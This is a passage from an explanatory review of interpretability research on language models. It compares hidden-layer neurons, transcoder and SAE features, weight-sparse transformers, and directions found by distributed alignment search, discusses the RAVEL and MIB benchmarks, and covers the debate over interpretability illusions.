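A transcoder about 30 times larger had only about twice as many stable features. The largest had 22,000, close to the 20,480 units in the layer when each neuron's two signs are counted separately. Many of the other features had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, so they may partly reflect chance. Transcoders trained with a different activation function also had a substantial number of stable features that didn't match neurons, so this pattern is not universal.

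In the same layer, the typical feature that matched a neuron's weights was active only about a third as often as the neuron. The strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but weaker activations were harder to interpret. Transcoders may therefore capture only the clearest part of what a neuron does.

Learned features have an advantage over neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. The chosen neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, but in the text that activated them most strongly, they were almost never responding to the right phrase. The transcoder features were in 75.6% of cases. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also responded to other things. The transcoder combined a few neurons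 at a time into more selective features, some of them specific to "red".

It is less certain whether the model itself uses such features. Replacing an MLP block with its most active neurons and a small trained correction kept the model's predictions closer to the original than replacing it with a transcoder did, although the transcoder rebuilt the block's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. Without the correction, however, the transcoder did better on both measures.

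### Training a model with few connections

Developers could train a model whose neurons are easier to understand, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by limiting the number of connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't easily combine many features, and spreading a concept over many neurons uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

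They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average over the training data. Using these averages makes the test stricter than using averages over the task's own prompts. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating the circuits severely harmed performance, so they passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

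The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block activates on both single and double opening marks. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single mark. An attention head finds the opening mark with the first neuron, then copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it. The second neuron behaves much like a program variable with two possible values.

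The researchers used their explanation of another circuit to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. They proposed that the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. An irrelevant opening bracket in a comment should then make the model treat a simple list as nested, and a nested list that is very long should dilute the signal until the model treats it as simple. The full model made both mistakes, which makes the explanation much more convincing than if it had only fit the examples used to find it.

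Even in these models, only some units had the same meaning throughout the training data, and concepts in harder tasks were still spread over several units. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only nine of them.

A bigger obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones.

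As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The ordinary model had only four layers, so it is unclear whether this would work for a large one.

### Testing whether a direction is a variable

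A direction can encode a variable even if no single neuron does. Suppose grammatical number is -1 for singular and 1 for plural, and tense is -1 for present and 1 for past. Neuron 1's activation is number plus tense, and neuron 2's is number minus tense. A researcher wants to copy activations from a plural past-tense verb to make a singular verb plural without changing its tense.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Number | Tense |
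|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verb | -2 | 0 | singular | present |
| Source verb | 2 | 0 | plural | past |
| Neuron 1 copied | 2 | 0 | plural | past |
| Neuron 2 copied | -2 | 0 | singular | present |
| Direction (1, 1) copied | 0 | 2 | plural | present |

Copying neuron 1 changes both grammatical number and tense, and copying neuron 2 changes neither. Copying only the activations' component along (1, 1) changes number but not tense, because the two neurons' tense contributions cancel in that direction.

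Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first writes a simple program that might describe how the model solves a task, and chooses one of its variables. For each pair of inputs, the program gives the answer that should result if the variable took its value from the source input while everything else stayed the same. The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the model:

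new h = h + (u·s − u·h)u

Here h and s are the activations on the original and source inputs, and u is a direction of length 1. Gradient descent adjusts u, but not the model's weights, to make the model's answers match the program's as often as possible. The final score is the share of matches on new pairs. If one direction isn't enough, DAS can use several perpendicular ones.

This is a more demanding test than ablation, because the model must give the right new answer for each value of the variable, not just lose the old one. But it requires a hypothesis and labelled examples, so it can't discover variables that nobody has thought of. DAS is also very flexible. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, it can adjust 4,096 numbers to fit the desired answers, whereas a search for one neuron can only choose from a fixed list.

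### RAVEL and MIB

Two benchmarks compare these units directly. RAVEL, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests whether a method can separate different facts about the same thing. If a researcher copies the "country" part of the activations for Tokyo into a prompt about Paris, the model should answer "Japan" when asked for the country but still "Europe" when asked for the continent. The benchmark gives one score for making the intended change (sufficiency) and another for leaving the other attributes alone (specificity).

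In Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of DAS trained on both goals at once. The researchers concluded that interpretability has to go beyond individual neurons, but they tested activations from the running state, whose coordinates have no privileged basis. The result is good evidence that directions separate attributes better than those coordinates do, and much weaker evidence about neurons in the MLP block's hidden layer.

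MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a part on variables that resembles RAVEL and covers several tasks and models. DAS again did best, while SAE features did no better than the standard coordinates of the same vectors. This is stronger evidence against SAEs than for neurons, because there is no special reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful.

The other part of MIB evaluates methods for finding circuits. Its main error measure is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. Arora and colleagues found that RelP had an average error of 0.08 on the Llama model, compared with 0.74 for random selection. They call RelP the best method on the benchmark, but a simpler gradient method had the same average. The units in this test were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the result supports the attribution method but doesn't directly help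 decide between neurons and features.

### A direction that works through an unused path

DAS can find a direction that changes the answer correctly even though the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network. It has three hidden neurons, and for an input x their activations are x, 0 and x. The output is

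2 × (neuron 2) + (neuron 3)

Neuron 2 is always zero, so the output, x, comes entirely from neuron 3. Neuron 1 also holds x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Suppose a researcher copies activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What is copied | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
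| Direction (1, 1, 0) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row mixes neurons 1 and 2, neither of which contributes to the normal output. But the patch raises both by 2. Neuron 1 supplies the information about x, and neuron 2 passes it on through a connection that is normally inactive. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network uses this direction to represent x, as it does neuron 3.

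Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of identifying who receives an object, and also in factual recall. They linked it to rank-one edits such as ROME, which can work through an inactive path in the same way. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

One way to detect the problem is to split the direction into a part that can directly affect the output through later computation and a part that can't. If the direction is genuine, patching the first part alone should work about as well as patching the whole direction. In the example, the first part is neuron 2, and patching it alone has no effect.

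Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad. They said it also covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to keep, including some that Makelov's team would accept. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions.

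The reply is a good reason not to reject every direction that fails the splitting test. In the small network, however, a perfect result on the output still comes from a path the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues did not reject the method, and they showed it succeeding in a case where earlier work on the circuit had indicated where to look. A DAS result is therefore most convincing when independent evidence shows that the model normally uses the direction.

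### Which unit passes which test

The trade-off between specificity and stability that Li and Subramani found for neurons persisted when they repeated their experiments with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Silencing a task's own features removed 28.3% more of the original accuracy than silencing those of other tasks, almost the same as the 29.7% for neurons. Features also did about as well as neurons on necessity and recurred across examples only slightly more often. Li and Subramani call these results preliminary because they cover only one model.

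Hidden-layer neurons now do about as well as SAE features on necessity and sufficiency for one narrow task, and they leave no reconstruction error and require no second network. Learned features are better for reading a narrow concept, such as a particular phrase, although it is less clear that the model uses them. Directions found by DAS have the best record for changing one property while leaving others alone, provided the researcher already knows which property to look for and checks that the model uses the direction.

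No unit is clearly the most stable. Neurons are fixed parts of a model, so two research groups studying the same model choose from the same list, whereas two transcoders trained on that model can learn mostly different features. But the groups may still choose different neurons for the same behaviour. Choosing the wrong unit can explain why some single neurons seem to have several meanings and why some earlier circuits were so large, but not why the selected units change from one example to the next, because learned features have nearly the same problem.
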